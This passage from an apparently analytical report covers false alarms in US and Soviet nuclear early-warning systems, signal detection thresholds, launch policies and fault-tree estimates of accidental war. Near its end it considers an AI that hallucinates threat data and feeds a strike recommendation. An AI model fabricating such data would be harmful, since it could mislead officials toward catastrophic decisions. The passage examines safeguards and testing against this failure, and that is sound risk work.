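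Whoever compiled the yearly figures may have left out calls that ended quickly or used a stricter definition. Outsiders could not see the discrepancy for decades, because the Carter Presidential Library did not release Odom's memoranda until 2013. The National Security Archive published a set of them with *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### The Soviet Union and Russia

No public report like Hart and Goldwater's exists for the Soviet Union or Russia. Outsiders know of two serious incidents but have no count of the minor ones.

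In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether to believe the warning. His superiors reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts that Petrov took five minutes to decide that the alarm was probably false. He was right. Sunlight reflected off cloud tops had triggered the alarm. He later told The Washington Post that he had expected a real first strike to be overwhelming, not "only five missiles".

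Nothing in the satellite's data showed that the launches were false, so Petrov relied on an argument about American strategy. His test could only catch an alarm that showed too small an attack. It would have failed in November 1979, when, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, American displays showed the all-out strike everybody expected, on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Petrov's test would also have dismissed a real attack that began with a handful of missiles. For a tester, 1983 is therefore one false alarm at the sensor, which one officer stopped using a rule that carries a risk of missed detection.

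Most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own interviews. It is also unclear how much depended on him. Under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, the General Staff would have waited for signs of nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so a mistaken report from him would probably not have been enough to start a war.

In January 1995, Russian warning crews detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and took it for a possible Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Barrett and colleagues rate this incident as roughly equivalent to a US missile attack conference in which the leaders decided not to retaliate. They rate 1983 one level lower, as a threat assessment conference that went no further. If they are right, the only known alarm in either country to reach the top level occurred in Russia, which has the thinner record. As in March 1980, the sensors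 had detected a real object in flight, and the error was in identifying it.

These two cases can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many other alarms there were. People learned of these two because they were dramatic enough for someone to talk about.

### From a count to a rate

The American count of four threat assessment conferences in 18 months works out to about 2.7 a year. If conferences occur at random around a steady average, the 95% interval for that average is roughly 0.7 to 6.8 a year. A later section explains the exact method used to calculate it. If there were 2.7 false conferences a year and one real attack in 1,000 years, the chance that a given conference was called in response to a real attack would be about 1 in 2,700.

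The interval reflects only the small number of events. It leaves out the choice of what to count and over which period, and this matters about as much:

| What one counts | Number | Period | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All threat assessment conferences on the senators' list | 4 | 18 months | 2.7 | 0.7 to 6.8 |
| Only those that began with a sensor | 2 | 18 months | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
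| The senators' four and Odom's three from early 1978 | at least 7 | 30 months | at least 2.8 | 1.1 to 5.8 |
| The senators' four, if 1977 to 1983 had no others | 4 | 7 years | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The figure in the first row is probably too high as a long-run average. The senators studied these 18 months because of the alerts in June 1980, and counting the alerts that prompted the study inflates the average. The last row corrects for this by including quieter years, but it relies on yearly figures that Odom's memorandum contradicts.

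The second row is the relevant one for evaluating a new detection algorithm. Better sensor software might have prevented the conferences of October 1979 and March 1980. It could not have prevented the false alarms caused by the simulated attack and the chip, so even a perfect detector would have removed only half of the serious false alarms on the list. The rates also come from equipment that is mostly no longer in use. The Oregon radar that reported the missile in October 1979 was already old, and the Air Force was about to replace it.

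The record contains no information about missed detections. A conference begins when a sensor or computer flags something, so a launch that the system failed to detect was not counted. Measuring misses would require a separate list of real launches, such as Soviet missile tests, to compare with the sensor reports. No such comparison is public for these years.

The widely quoted counts also stop in 1984, which leaves the four decades of operation since then without a count. Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, wrote in the early 1990s that failures of the warning system continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. That is some evidence that the later system, or its crews, handled errors better, but it doesn't tell us how many false alarms occurred.

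Behaviour in a crisis is even harder to estimate. False warnings, some involving NORAD, occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis and remained almost unknown for many years, but they are evidence from only one crisis and an older system. Wright argues that the officers found it easier to doubt the apparent attack of November 1979 because tension was low. If he is right, we can't assume that officers would dismiss a false warning as quickly when both countries expect war.

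### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. In their view "the total system worked properly", because the people in it recognised the machines' error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They thought that sending bomber crews to their aircraft was a sensible precaution, and that many further steps, all under senior control, would have been needed before an attack.

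Brown had drawn much the same lesson from the November 1979 false alarm, which he told Carter was reassuring overall. By June 1980, the chip incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and he considered the situation very serious, though he still trusted the human safeguards. As the senior official responsible for the system, he also worried that false alarms would lead to missed detections, and he was determined that crews should not start ignoring real warnings.

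Critics describe the same events as near misses. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, calls the November 1979 incident one of the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. Phillips concluded that the warning system was unreliable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote at the time that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. He also thought the false alerts might have ended worse during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

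The two sides disagree about some of the facts. Kimball writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert in November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter in a secret report that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. He had a motive to play the incident down, but misleading the president in a classified document would have been a serious step. Missile crews may have received a preliminary warning that Brown did not count as a change of alert.

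But the argument is mostly about what would have happened under slightly different conditions, and four cases can't settle that. If one in four false threat assessment conferences escalated to a missile attack conference, there would still be a 32% chance of seeing none in four. Seven conferences without one are better evidence, but the chance of that would still be 13%. The senators' finding is convincing for June 1980, when the numbers jumped about at random and every sensor screen was empty. It is much weaker as a prediction of how the system would handle the next false alarm, especially one like November's.

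Nor could the designers of software that hid the sensors' own data from crews claim this record of caught errors for their system.

The senators' counts left out a second kind of harm, which is that American alert measures might look threatening to Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American false alarm by raising their own alert. One official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

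The most famous evidence for a near miss is a telephone call, but accounts of it conflict. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 guide dates the call to 9 November 1979, but that alert came in the morning and was over in minutes. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, but Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a reprint of Kimball's article, places it during the 1979 incident.

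June fits the call better than November. The false data that night began at about 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, and the displays showed first 200 missiles and later about 2,000. The exercise tapes that Gates mentions come from the November false alarm, so someone has probably confused the two. But if the call came in June, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation during an alert that, by Brown's account, the duty officers had considered probably false from the start.

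## Choosing how much evidence should trigger a warning

The warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, but not so sensitive that they overwhelm the command posts with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". It would remain even if no chip ever failed, because a sensor of a given quality can catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms. Somebody therefore has to choose the warning threshold, the amount of evidence at which the system reports an attack.

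### Two curves and a cut-off

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how well a receiver picks a signal out of noise. It treats a detector as reducing all its readings to one score, which is higher the more the readings resemble an attack. Sunlight on a cloud sometimes scores high and a real missile may score low, so the range of scores without an attack overlaps the range during attacks. The system warns when the score is above a threshold. The false alarm probability is the share of no-attack scores above the threshold, and the missed-detection probability is the share of attack scores below it.

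In the standard version, which Landy sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*, both spreads are bell curves of the same width. The worked detector from earlier sections decides every ten minutes, gives a false alarm in 1 of 100,000 decisions and misses 0.1% of attacks. It fits this version if the averages of the two curves lie 7.36 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width). Raising its threshold then has these effects:

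| Threshold, in standard deviations above the no-attack average | False alarms | Attacks missed | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 (the worked detector) | once in 1.9 years | 0.1% | 75 to 1 |
| 4.70 | once in 15 years | 0.4% | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.47 | once in 840 years | 3% | 526,000 to 1 |

The last column shows how strongly a score that just reaches the threshold favours attack. The likelihood ratio of 100,000 to 1 given earlier is for all of this detector's alarms together, and a borderline alarm is much weaker evidence.

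The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false alarm probability for every possible threshold. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Changing the threshold moves the detector to a different point on the same curve, whereas better sensors or software raise the curve.

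A tester who sees only one pair of error rates can't tell a better filter from a stricter threshold. In Swets and colleagues' illustration, a radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer catches 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. With the same skill, she catches 95 and wrongly flags 50 if she acts on a 2% chance. An 80% cut in false missile tracks, like the one Northrop Grumman reported, could likewise come from either change.

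Testers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. This number is close to useless for missile warning, because nearly all of the area lies at false alarm rates too high for any warning system. The detector in the worked example has an area of about 0.9999999 and still raises a false alarm every two years.

People also have thresholds, which may differ from person to person. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Warning crews train together far more closely than those technicians did, but the study is a reason to measure the threshold each crew applies rather than assume it matches the manual.

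The assumption that scores follow bell curves is the weakest part of the calculation. The figures in the table depend on how often harmless events score four or five standard deviations above average, and nobody has enough data to know the shape of the curve that far out. Rare events such as a sun glint or a test tape could make very high scores much more common than a bell curve implies.

### Weighing the two errors

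If somebody is willing to put a cost on each error, the theory says where the threshold belongs. The system should warn when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid A)}{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{no }A)}\;>\;\frac{C_{F}\times P(\text{no }A)}{C_{M}\times P(A)}$$

where *A* is an attack, *C<sub>F</sub>* is the cost of a false alarm and *C<sub>M</sub>* is the cost of a miss. Each cost is the extra harm of being wrong compared with being right. The rule follows from Bayes' rule plus one comparison, between the average harm of warning and the average harm of staying silent on the same evidence.

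For the detector in the worked example, assuming one attack in 1,000 years, the odds against an attack in any ten minutes are about 53 million to 1. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a warning is justified only when the evidence is at least 53 million divided by 100, or about 500,000, times as likely under attack as without one. Moving the threshold to this level, shown in the last row of the table, makes misses 30 times as common but cuts the average total harm about 125-fold, because nearly all the harm at the old threshold came from false alarms.

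The same rule can be expressed as a probability. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, one should warn whenever the chance of attack is above about 1%. An ordinary alarm from the example detector has a 1 in 530 chance of being real, which is below that threshold. During the 13-day crisis with a 1% chance of attack, an alarm is 35% likely to be real, well above the threshold.

Landy says airport baggage screeners face the same conflict. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a lenient one. He adds that people are bad at finding the best threshold when the odds are far from even. The odds in missile warning are also extremely far from even, so a crew's intuition about the right threshold deserves little trust.

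### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

Many detectors do not take into account the base rate or the harm from each type of error. Under the Neyman-Pearson approach, the designer sets the highest acceptable false alarm probability and then maximizes the probability of detection within that limit. The best detector still compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, but the permitted false alarm rate determines the cut-off.

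Constant false alarm rate radar applies this idea continuously. For each small patch of sky, the radar measures the average power of the echoes in neighbouring patches and reports a target only if the power in the patch exceeds a set multiple of that average. In plain receiver noise, a multiple of 11.5 gives a false alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per patch. When the noise rises, the threshold rises with it, which keeps the false alarm rate constant but causes the radar to miss fainter targets. The method fails where the neighbouring patches are unlike the one under test, for example at the edge of a rain cloud.

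Fixing the false alarm rate is practical because a tester can check it against data, whereas nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack. A contract can specify the rate, and holding it fixed keeps the crews' workload steady. But choosing the rate still requires a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Someone who accepts the false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 in the worked example, and who thinks that attacks come once in 1,000 years, is acting as if a miss were about 700,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They may believe that, but they should say so openly. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that signal detection theory requires base-rate information to place a threshold. The Neyman-Pearson method lets a designer build a detector without the base rate, but deciding whether the detector is worth having still requires it.

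Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but neglected the false alarm rate, and manufacturers complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut off their collision warnings because the alarms badly distracted pilots and controllers. It also considered a luggage scanner that caught 95% of plastic explosives but wrongly flagged 5% of other bags, an estimated 5 million false alarms for every bomb.

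### A threshold for each action

The costs depend on what a warning sets in motion. A false alarm that makes a bomber crew start its engines is a nuisance, and a false alarm that launches missiles is a nuclear war. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds at once where there are several graded actions to choose from. Here is how that might look for missile warning, with invented cost ratios:

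| Action | Assumed costs | Chance of attack needed | Likelihood ratio needed in an ordinary year | Likelihood ratio needed in a crisis with a 1% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber crews start engines | a miss is 10,000 times as bad | 0.01% | 5,300 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Senior officials convene | a miss is 100 times as bad | 1% | 526,000 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| The president launches before impact | a false alarm is 100 times as bad | 99% | 5.3 billion to 1 | 19 million to 1 |

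In an ordinary year, an alarm from one detector in the worked example, at 100,000 to 1, justifies only starting the engines. In the crisis, it also justifies the conference, but it does not justify a launch in either case.

**Bomber crews.** Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers upon any indication of attack, which is about the lowest possible threshold. The argument for this was that crews can shut their engines down again, while bombers caught on the runway are lost. The comparison of feeds that SAC ordered afterwards raised the evidence required and added little delay. The argument for a low threshold is also weaker now because the United States took its bombers off alert in 1991. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, they now need up to 24 hours to take off with nuclear weapons. A warning half an hour before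 impact won't save them unless a crisis has already put them back on alert.

A conference called on a false warning takes senior officials' time and may bring them closer to a mistake, but it also gives them a chance to find the error. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. Satellites detect the launch after one minute. By the fourth minute, the warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America, and medium is enough to notify the president. Radar does not confirm the attack until ten to fifteen minutes after launch, so the officials convene with only satellite data.

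Blair also says that Presidents George W. Bush and Obama received real-time notice of ambiguous threats on several occasions, which had never happened during the Cold War. He attributes this to newer missiles that change course, making their landing points unpredictable. Such missiles increase the overlap between the two curves, so if the threshold stays the same, the error rates rise even though nothing in the warning system has broken.

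Penalties on the crew can also move the threshold. According to Blair, crews in the two most frightening American false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three that the procedure allowed, and their superiors fired them on the spot. If he is right, the next crew would have had a reason to settle for less evidence, because a slow answer could get them fired.

**Launching.** Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The 99% in the table assumes that failing to launch in time is bad but not fatal, because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. Much of the argument about launch policy is about how the harm of this error compares with the harm of launching on a false alarm. Somebody who expects a first strike to end all chance of retaliation would put the two closer together. If they were equal, the required probability would fall to 50%.

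Two independent detectors like the one in the worked example together provide evidence of about 10 billion to 1, enough to meet the launch threshold in an ordinary year. If 1% of their false alarms share a cause, the combined evidence is only about 10 million to 1, which is 1/500 of what the threshold requires in an ordinary year and half of what it requires in the crisis.

A warning system with one threshold can't serve all three purposes. A threshold high enough for a launch decision leaves the crews too little time to protect anything, while one low enough for the bombers means the president is called about alarms that are almost certainly false. Detection software should therefore report a score or a likelihood ratio instead of just "attack", and testers should measure its error rates at each threshold somebody will act on.

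Separate thresholds don't make the stages independent, though. General Lee Butler, the last commander of SAC, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". If he was right, a lenient threshold for calling the conference partly undoes a strict one for launching.

### Two out of three

According to Bruce Blair's research up to the early 1990s, NORAD's threshold for high confidence was positive signs from any two of satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. In calm times, this meant both satellites and radar had to be positive. In a crisis, the intelligence was already positive, so either satellites or radar was enough. Barrett and colleagues describe a stricter calm-time practice, taken from Marsh's 1985 thesis, in which more than one radar had to confirm a launch. It is not publicly known whether NORAD still uses either rule.

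Under the cost rule, a warning should require less evidence in a crisis. Going from an ordinary year to a crisis with a 1% chance of attack shortens the odds against attack about 280-fold, so the evidence required should fall by the same factor. The two-of-three rule instead drops an entire sensor, which lowers the required evidence 100,000-fold if the two sensors err independently. That would make sense only if tension were so high that officials expected an attack within about four days.

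The verdict on the rule can reverse if the sensors share causes of error. If 1% of false alarms have a common cause, an alarm from the second sensor multiplies the odds that the warning is true by only about 100, while the crisis multiplies them by 280. A single alarm in the crisis is then more likely to be true than a double alarm in an ordinary year, 35% against 16%. The rule is therefore reckless if the sensors are independent, but defensible if they are not and the crisis doesn't also make false alarms more frequent. To judge the rule, a tester needs a measurement of the sensors' independence more than a measurement of either sensor's accuracy.

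The Soviet Union and Russia seem to have compensated for a missing sensor by requiring more evidence from the remaining one. According to the Russian sources that Barrett and colleagues quote, the warning system can declare a missile attack from radar data alone, but the criteria for identifying targets may then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Under signal detection theory, raising the threshold on one sensor is the right response to losing the other, though it takes time.

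### Launch on warning, launch under attack, or decide later

Blair calls the whole American procedure launch on warning, but in this report's terms it is launch under attack, because in his timeline radar confirmation comes before the president's decision. Launch under attack requires detection by two types of sensors rather than just one.

Waiting for the second family leaves a president several minutes less to decide. In Barrett and colleagues' best guesses, taken from a 1980s study, an American president has about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by intercontinental missiles under launch on warning, and about 15 under launch under attack. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the president has about three minutes under the first policy and practically none under the second. Blair thinks a president would have only about six minutes even against intercontinental missiles.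 Marsh modelled both policies in 1985 and concluded that accidental war was not very probable with launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning.

The deterrence case for being able to launch quickly is that missiles in silos can't move, so an enemy who could destroy them, along with the president and the command posts, might be tempted to try. The policy also came partly from war planners' wish to strike Soviet missiles and bases as soon as warning arrived (National Security Archive, 2019). The vulnerability argument still has defenders. According to a critic writing in War on the Rocks, Nuño and Standley propose training crews better for surprise launch orders, so that enemy warheads don't destroy the weapons first. A Pentagon think tank cited by Blair even sees an advantage in the possibility that a rushed president would overreact, because it makes Russia less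 sure that it could control the war.

Opponents of launch on warning reply that the missiles on submarines would survive anyway, so an attacker gains little by destroying the silos. Falcone and colleagues add that hundreds of silo-based missiles also survived in simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But surviving missiles also need a working command system. Blair, who wants to abolish launch on warning, thinks the American command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, which could leave submarines intact with nobody to give them an order. He sensibly wants the United States to build a command system that can survive, but until it exists, his evidence that the current one is fragile is the best argument for keeping launch on warning.

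The United States officially defends launch under attack by arguing that confirmation from multiple independent sensors, together with a judgement of the enemy's intent, makes a mistaken launch very unlikely while keeping the threat of prompt retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this description misleading, because nobody can know that a nuclear attack is under way until warheads explode. That is true, but a high enough probability of attack might still satisfy the cost rule. A submarine attack raises a harder objection, because there is no time for confirmation from a second sensor and the policy leaves the president to choose between acting on one sensor and not acting.

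Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed a policy called "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019). Under this policy, the president can order a retaliation that begins a few hours later. If the warning turns out to be false, the command system is undamaged and the president cancels the order. If the attack is real and kills the president, the order stands and the surviving forces carry it out. An enemy who knows this gains nothing by killing the president or by sowing doubt about the warning.

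The proposal is attractive under the cost rule because it reduces the harm from both errors. A false alarm leads to war only if the cancellation fails. If it fails one time in 100, the average harm from ordering retaliation on a false alarm falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the chance of attack needed to justify the order drops from 99% to 50%. The known false alarms also took less time to resolve than the extra hours would allow. In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, the command posts rejected every serious alarm well within an hour.

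Cancellation is also the scheme's weak point. Winnefeld says the scheme could go wrong only if a false warning and a presidential order coincided with the loss of the whole command system in peacetime, or if the president was incapacitated with no successor available. He calls the odds minuscule. But he treats these events as unrelated, and Falcone and colleagues describe how an opponent could cause them together, by faking an attack on several systems and then cutting communications. They think the delay and the alternative channels would make this hard, since a false attack leaves the network physically intact.

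Supporters also differ about what it should replace. Winnefeld would still let a president who is certain launch immediately, so an alarm as convincing as the one in November 1979 could still lead to a hasty order. Falcone and colleagues would drop launch under attack, which removes that danger but also gives up whatever deterrent value comes from missiles that might launch before they are hit. According to Blair, as of 2020 the Pentagon was under 2013 presidential guidance to rely less on launch on warning but keep it available.

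## Deriving tolerable error rates from the risk of accidental war

The cost rule requires a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A government could instead set a tolerable yearly chance of accidental nuclear war and work backwards to error rates that stay within that limit. This requires a model of how a false alarm leads to a launch, and analysts have built several since the 1980s. One gives about even odds of a dangerous false alarm in a single long crisis, while another implies a wait of more than 19,000 years, mostly because their assumptions differ.

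### How a false alarm becomes a launch

A fault tree starts with the failure one wants to avoid and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a missile alarm, to every possible outcome. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) credits a 1975 study of nuclear power plants with introducing both to nuclear engineering.

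In a simple fault tree for accidental war, a launch requires a serious false alarm, a decision to bring in the president, and an order to fire. Because all three are necessary, one multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the events before it. Any one of several faults could start a false alarm, so one adds their rates.

The models treat false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. If false alarms from cause *i* arrive *x<sub>i</sub>* times a year, and a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of them get past every safeguard, then

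$$x=\sum_i x_i\,p_i \qquad P(\text{at least one launch in } t \text{ years})=1-e^{-xt}$$

The record gives only weak support to the convenient assumption that false alarms are independent. In 1980, a faulty chip put false attacks on command post displays on three days within a ten-day period.

### Half of all long crises

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from a first alarm to a launch during a major crisis. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it. From NORAD's alarm data, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often crises occur.

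The result depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide compared with how long crews take to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues later used inputs from this work, including an average resolution time of about 3.5 minutes. They assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alarm is still open after *w* minutes is *e*<sup>−*w*/3.5</sup>. As an illustration much cruder than either model, suppose each superpower has 143 display conferences on possible threats a year, the American average for 1977 to 1983. A 30-day crisis then contains about 23 alarms across both sides.

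| Time to decide | Chance that a given alarm is still open | Chance of at least one such alarm in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 minutes (missile from a nearby submarine) | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 12 minutes | 3% | 53% |
| 20.25 minutes (intercontinental missile) | 0.3% | 7% |

Software that resolved alarms faster would therefore reduce the risk even if it raised as many of them. Cutting the average resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 2.5 minutes would lower the figure in the middle row from 53% to about 18%, provided the faster answers were as reliable. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential distribution rests on mathematical reasoning, not data. The dangerous alarms are the few that take unusually long to resolve, and nobody has published enough resolution times to show how common those are.

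### Once in 19,467 years

Marsh objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, two of the same authors. They had counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and had assumed that a country would retaliate automatically if it could not resolve one in time. Marsh counted only threat assessment conferences and put the rate at one a year, from six in six years. (Her table covers seven years, so the rate should be slightly lower.)

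She also drew up a timeline of the warning process. A satellite report takes about two minutes, and computer analysis takes another 30 seconds. Detection by a second kind of sensor takes three to seven more minutes, and carrying out a launch order takes three to six. That leaves a president about 14 to 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by intercontinental missiles, and zero to two and a half minutes if the missiles come from a submarine.

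Marsh used a rate of one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, one persistent false alarm would be enough, so she put the expected wait for an accidental war at no less than one year. Under launch under attack, a second kind of sensor must also raise a false alarm while the first alarm is still open. She allowed 27 minutes for this with intercontinental missiles. The probability is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which gives one double alarm in 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years. She regarded these figures as cautious because her alarm rate combined both kinds of sensor, so it included pairs of false alarms from the same kind, which would not be enough for a launch.

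The figures are conservative only if the two kinds of sensor err independently. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both, a double alarm would occur once in 100 years. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that some real events, such as the launch of a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead, could also look like an attack to both. Marsh's arithmetic can't support her conclusion that a president following this policy could be "virtually assured of making the correct response decision".

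### Between 1 in 100,000 and 7 in 100

Barrett and colleagues added estimates of how often crises occur, how often an alarm reaches the leaders, and how often leaders launch. They put the chance of a US-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6% a year, with 2% most likely, because the Cuban Missile Crisis is the only clear case in 50 years. They then ran the fault tree 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges like this one. One version of the tree allows leaders to launch on a false alarm at any time, and the other only in a crisis.

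| Yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | Calm times and crises | Crises only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The largest sources of uncertainty were the decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences, the mix of land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and the probability that leaders launch. In the crisis-only version, the result is also roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis.

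The launch probability has the least evidence behind it. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia's leaders did not launch. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so the average is one in two. A reader who thinks leaders would launch on one false alarm in 1,000 would get a far lower risk from the same tree.

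Disputes over the number of past false threat assessment conferences hardly affect the estimated rate of promotion to missile attack conferences. With two a year for 37 years, and none promoted, the same method gives an average promotion probability of 1 in 76, or about 0.026 promotions a year. With only one a year, the probability would be 1 in 39, and the rate would again be about 0.026. A new detector that halved future false alarms would still halve the risk from them, if the remaining ones were no more convincing than before.

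As a check on their estimates, Barrett and colleagues note that 37 years without an accidental war are grounds for rejecting a yearly probability above 8%. Their estimates fall below that limit, but almost any estimate would, so the check gives them little support.

### Working back from 1 in 10 million

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree on a numerical limit on risk, as regulators of civil nuclear power have done. They give the example of keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch under 1 in 10 million a year. To see whether a design meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree for each way an accident could begin. If an AI hallucinates threat data, for instance, another system might correct the data, an operator might check them against the original sensor feed, or both safeguards might fail and the false threat might shape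 a recommendation to strike. The analysts would then add up the risk across all the trees. If the total were too high, the designers would have to remove the risky use of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

With two serious false alarms a year, a limit of 1 in 10 million leaves

$$\frac{0.0000001}{2}=0.00000005$$

so all the later safeguards together may fail in no more than 5 of every 100 million alarms.

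Suppose that the people in the chain, from the watch crew to the president, would wrongly launch on one in 100 convincing false attacks. Convincing false attacks may then reach them only once in 100,000 years. A designer has to divide that allowance among the possible causes, for example like this:

| Cause of a convincing false attack | Share of the allowance | May occur once in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors misled together | 40% | 250,000 years |
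| Software and communications | 40% | 250,000 years |
| Causes nobody has thought of | 20% | 500,000 years |

If their errors are fully independent, the two detectors in the earlier example give a joint false alarm once in 190,000 years, slightly more often than is tolerable. If 1% of their false alarms have a common cause, they give one every 190 years, about 1,300 times too often. If people wrongly launched on only one in 10,000 false alarms, every tolerable rate would be 100 times higher, but the detectors with the 1% common cause would still fail.

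The limit also conflicts with the general goal Saltini and Pan derive it from, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapons being used. Even the bottom of Barrett and colleagues' lower range, 1 in 100,000 a year, is 100 times the limit. If Barrett and colleagues are even roughly right, the systems in service already exceed the limit, and an AI that cut the risk tenfold would still exceed it despite meeting the general goal.

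A limit on accidental launches doesn't constrain missed detections, because a switched-off warning system would never cause an accidental launch on a false alarm. The limit therefore needs a second requirement alongside it, such as a minimum detection probability for each type of attack, and none of these models includes one.

### Could any evidence show it?

If a safeguard handles *n* false alarms without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that it fails in no more than 5 of 100 million alarms would require about 60 million alarms without a failure, or 30 million years at two alarms a year.

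Splitting the safeguards into layers seems to solve this only if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each fail once in 270 alarms, all three fail together about 5 times in 100 million. Roughly 800 staged alarms without a failure would support the 1-in-270 rate for each layer, and that many exercises are feasible. But if a single cause defeated all three layers in one alarm out of 10,000, the combined failure rate would be 2,000 times too high, and 800 trials of each layer would probably never reveal it. A realistic simulated attack in the live data is one such cause, because the software, the crew and the officials would all see the same false picture.

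If there is a 2% chance each year of a 30-day crisis, and two serious false alarms a year, a false alarm would fall within a crisis about once in 300 years. Even if nothing could go wrong in calm times, leaders and crews in a crisis would have to keep all but about one in 33,000 of those alarms from leading to war. No exercise can reproduce the belief that war may really be coming, so evaluators could only assume that results from calm-time trials hold in a crisis.

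The general goal is easier to test. If a new detector replaces an old one and nothing after it changes, the probability that the later safeguards fail appears in both risks and cancels out, so only the ratio of the false alarm rates is needed. This comparison fails if operators trust the AI more than they trusted the old system, because the later safeguards have then changed too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing the software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, measuring how often it fabricates information, and simulating attacks on it. Several defense and nuclear agencies would write the proposed framework, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would run it with Strategic Command.

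Such tests could supply some of the branch probabilities for Saltini and Pan's event trees. But the proposal sets no numerical threshold for keeping a system out of service.

### Objections to the numbers

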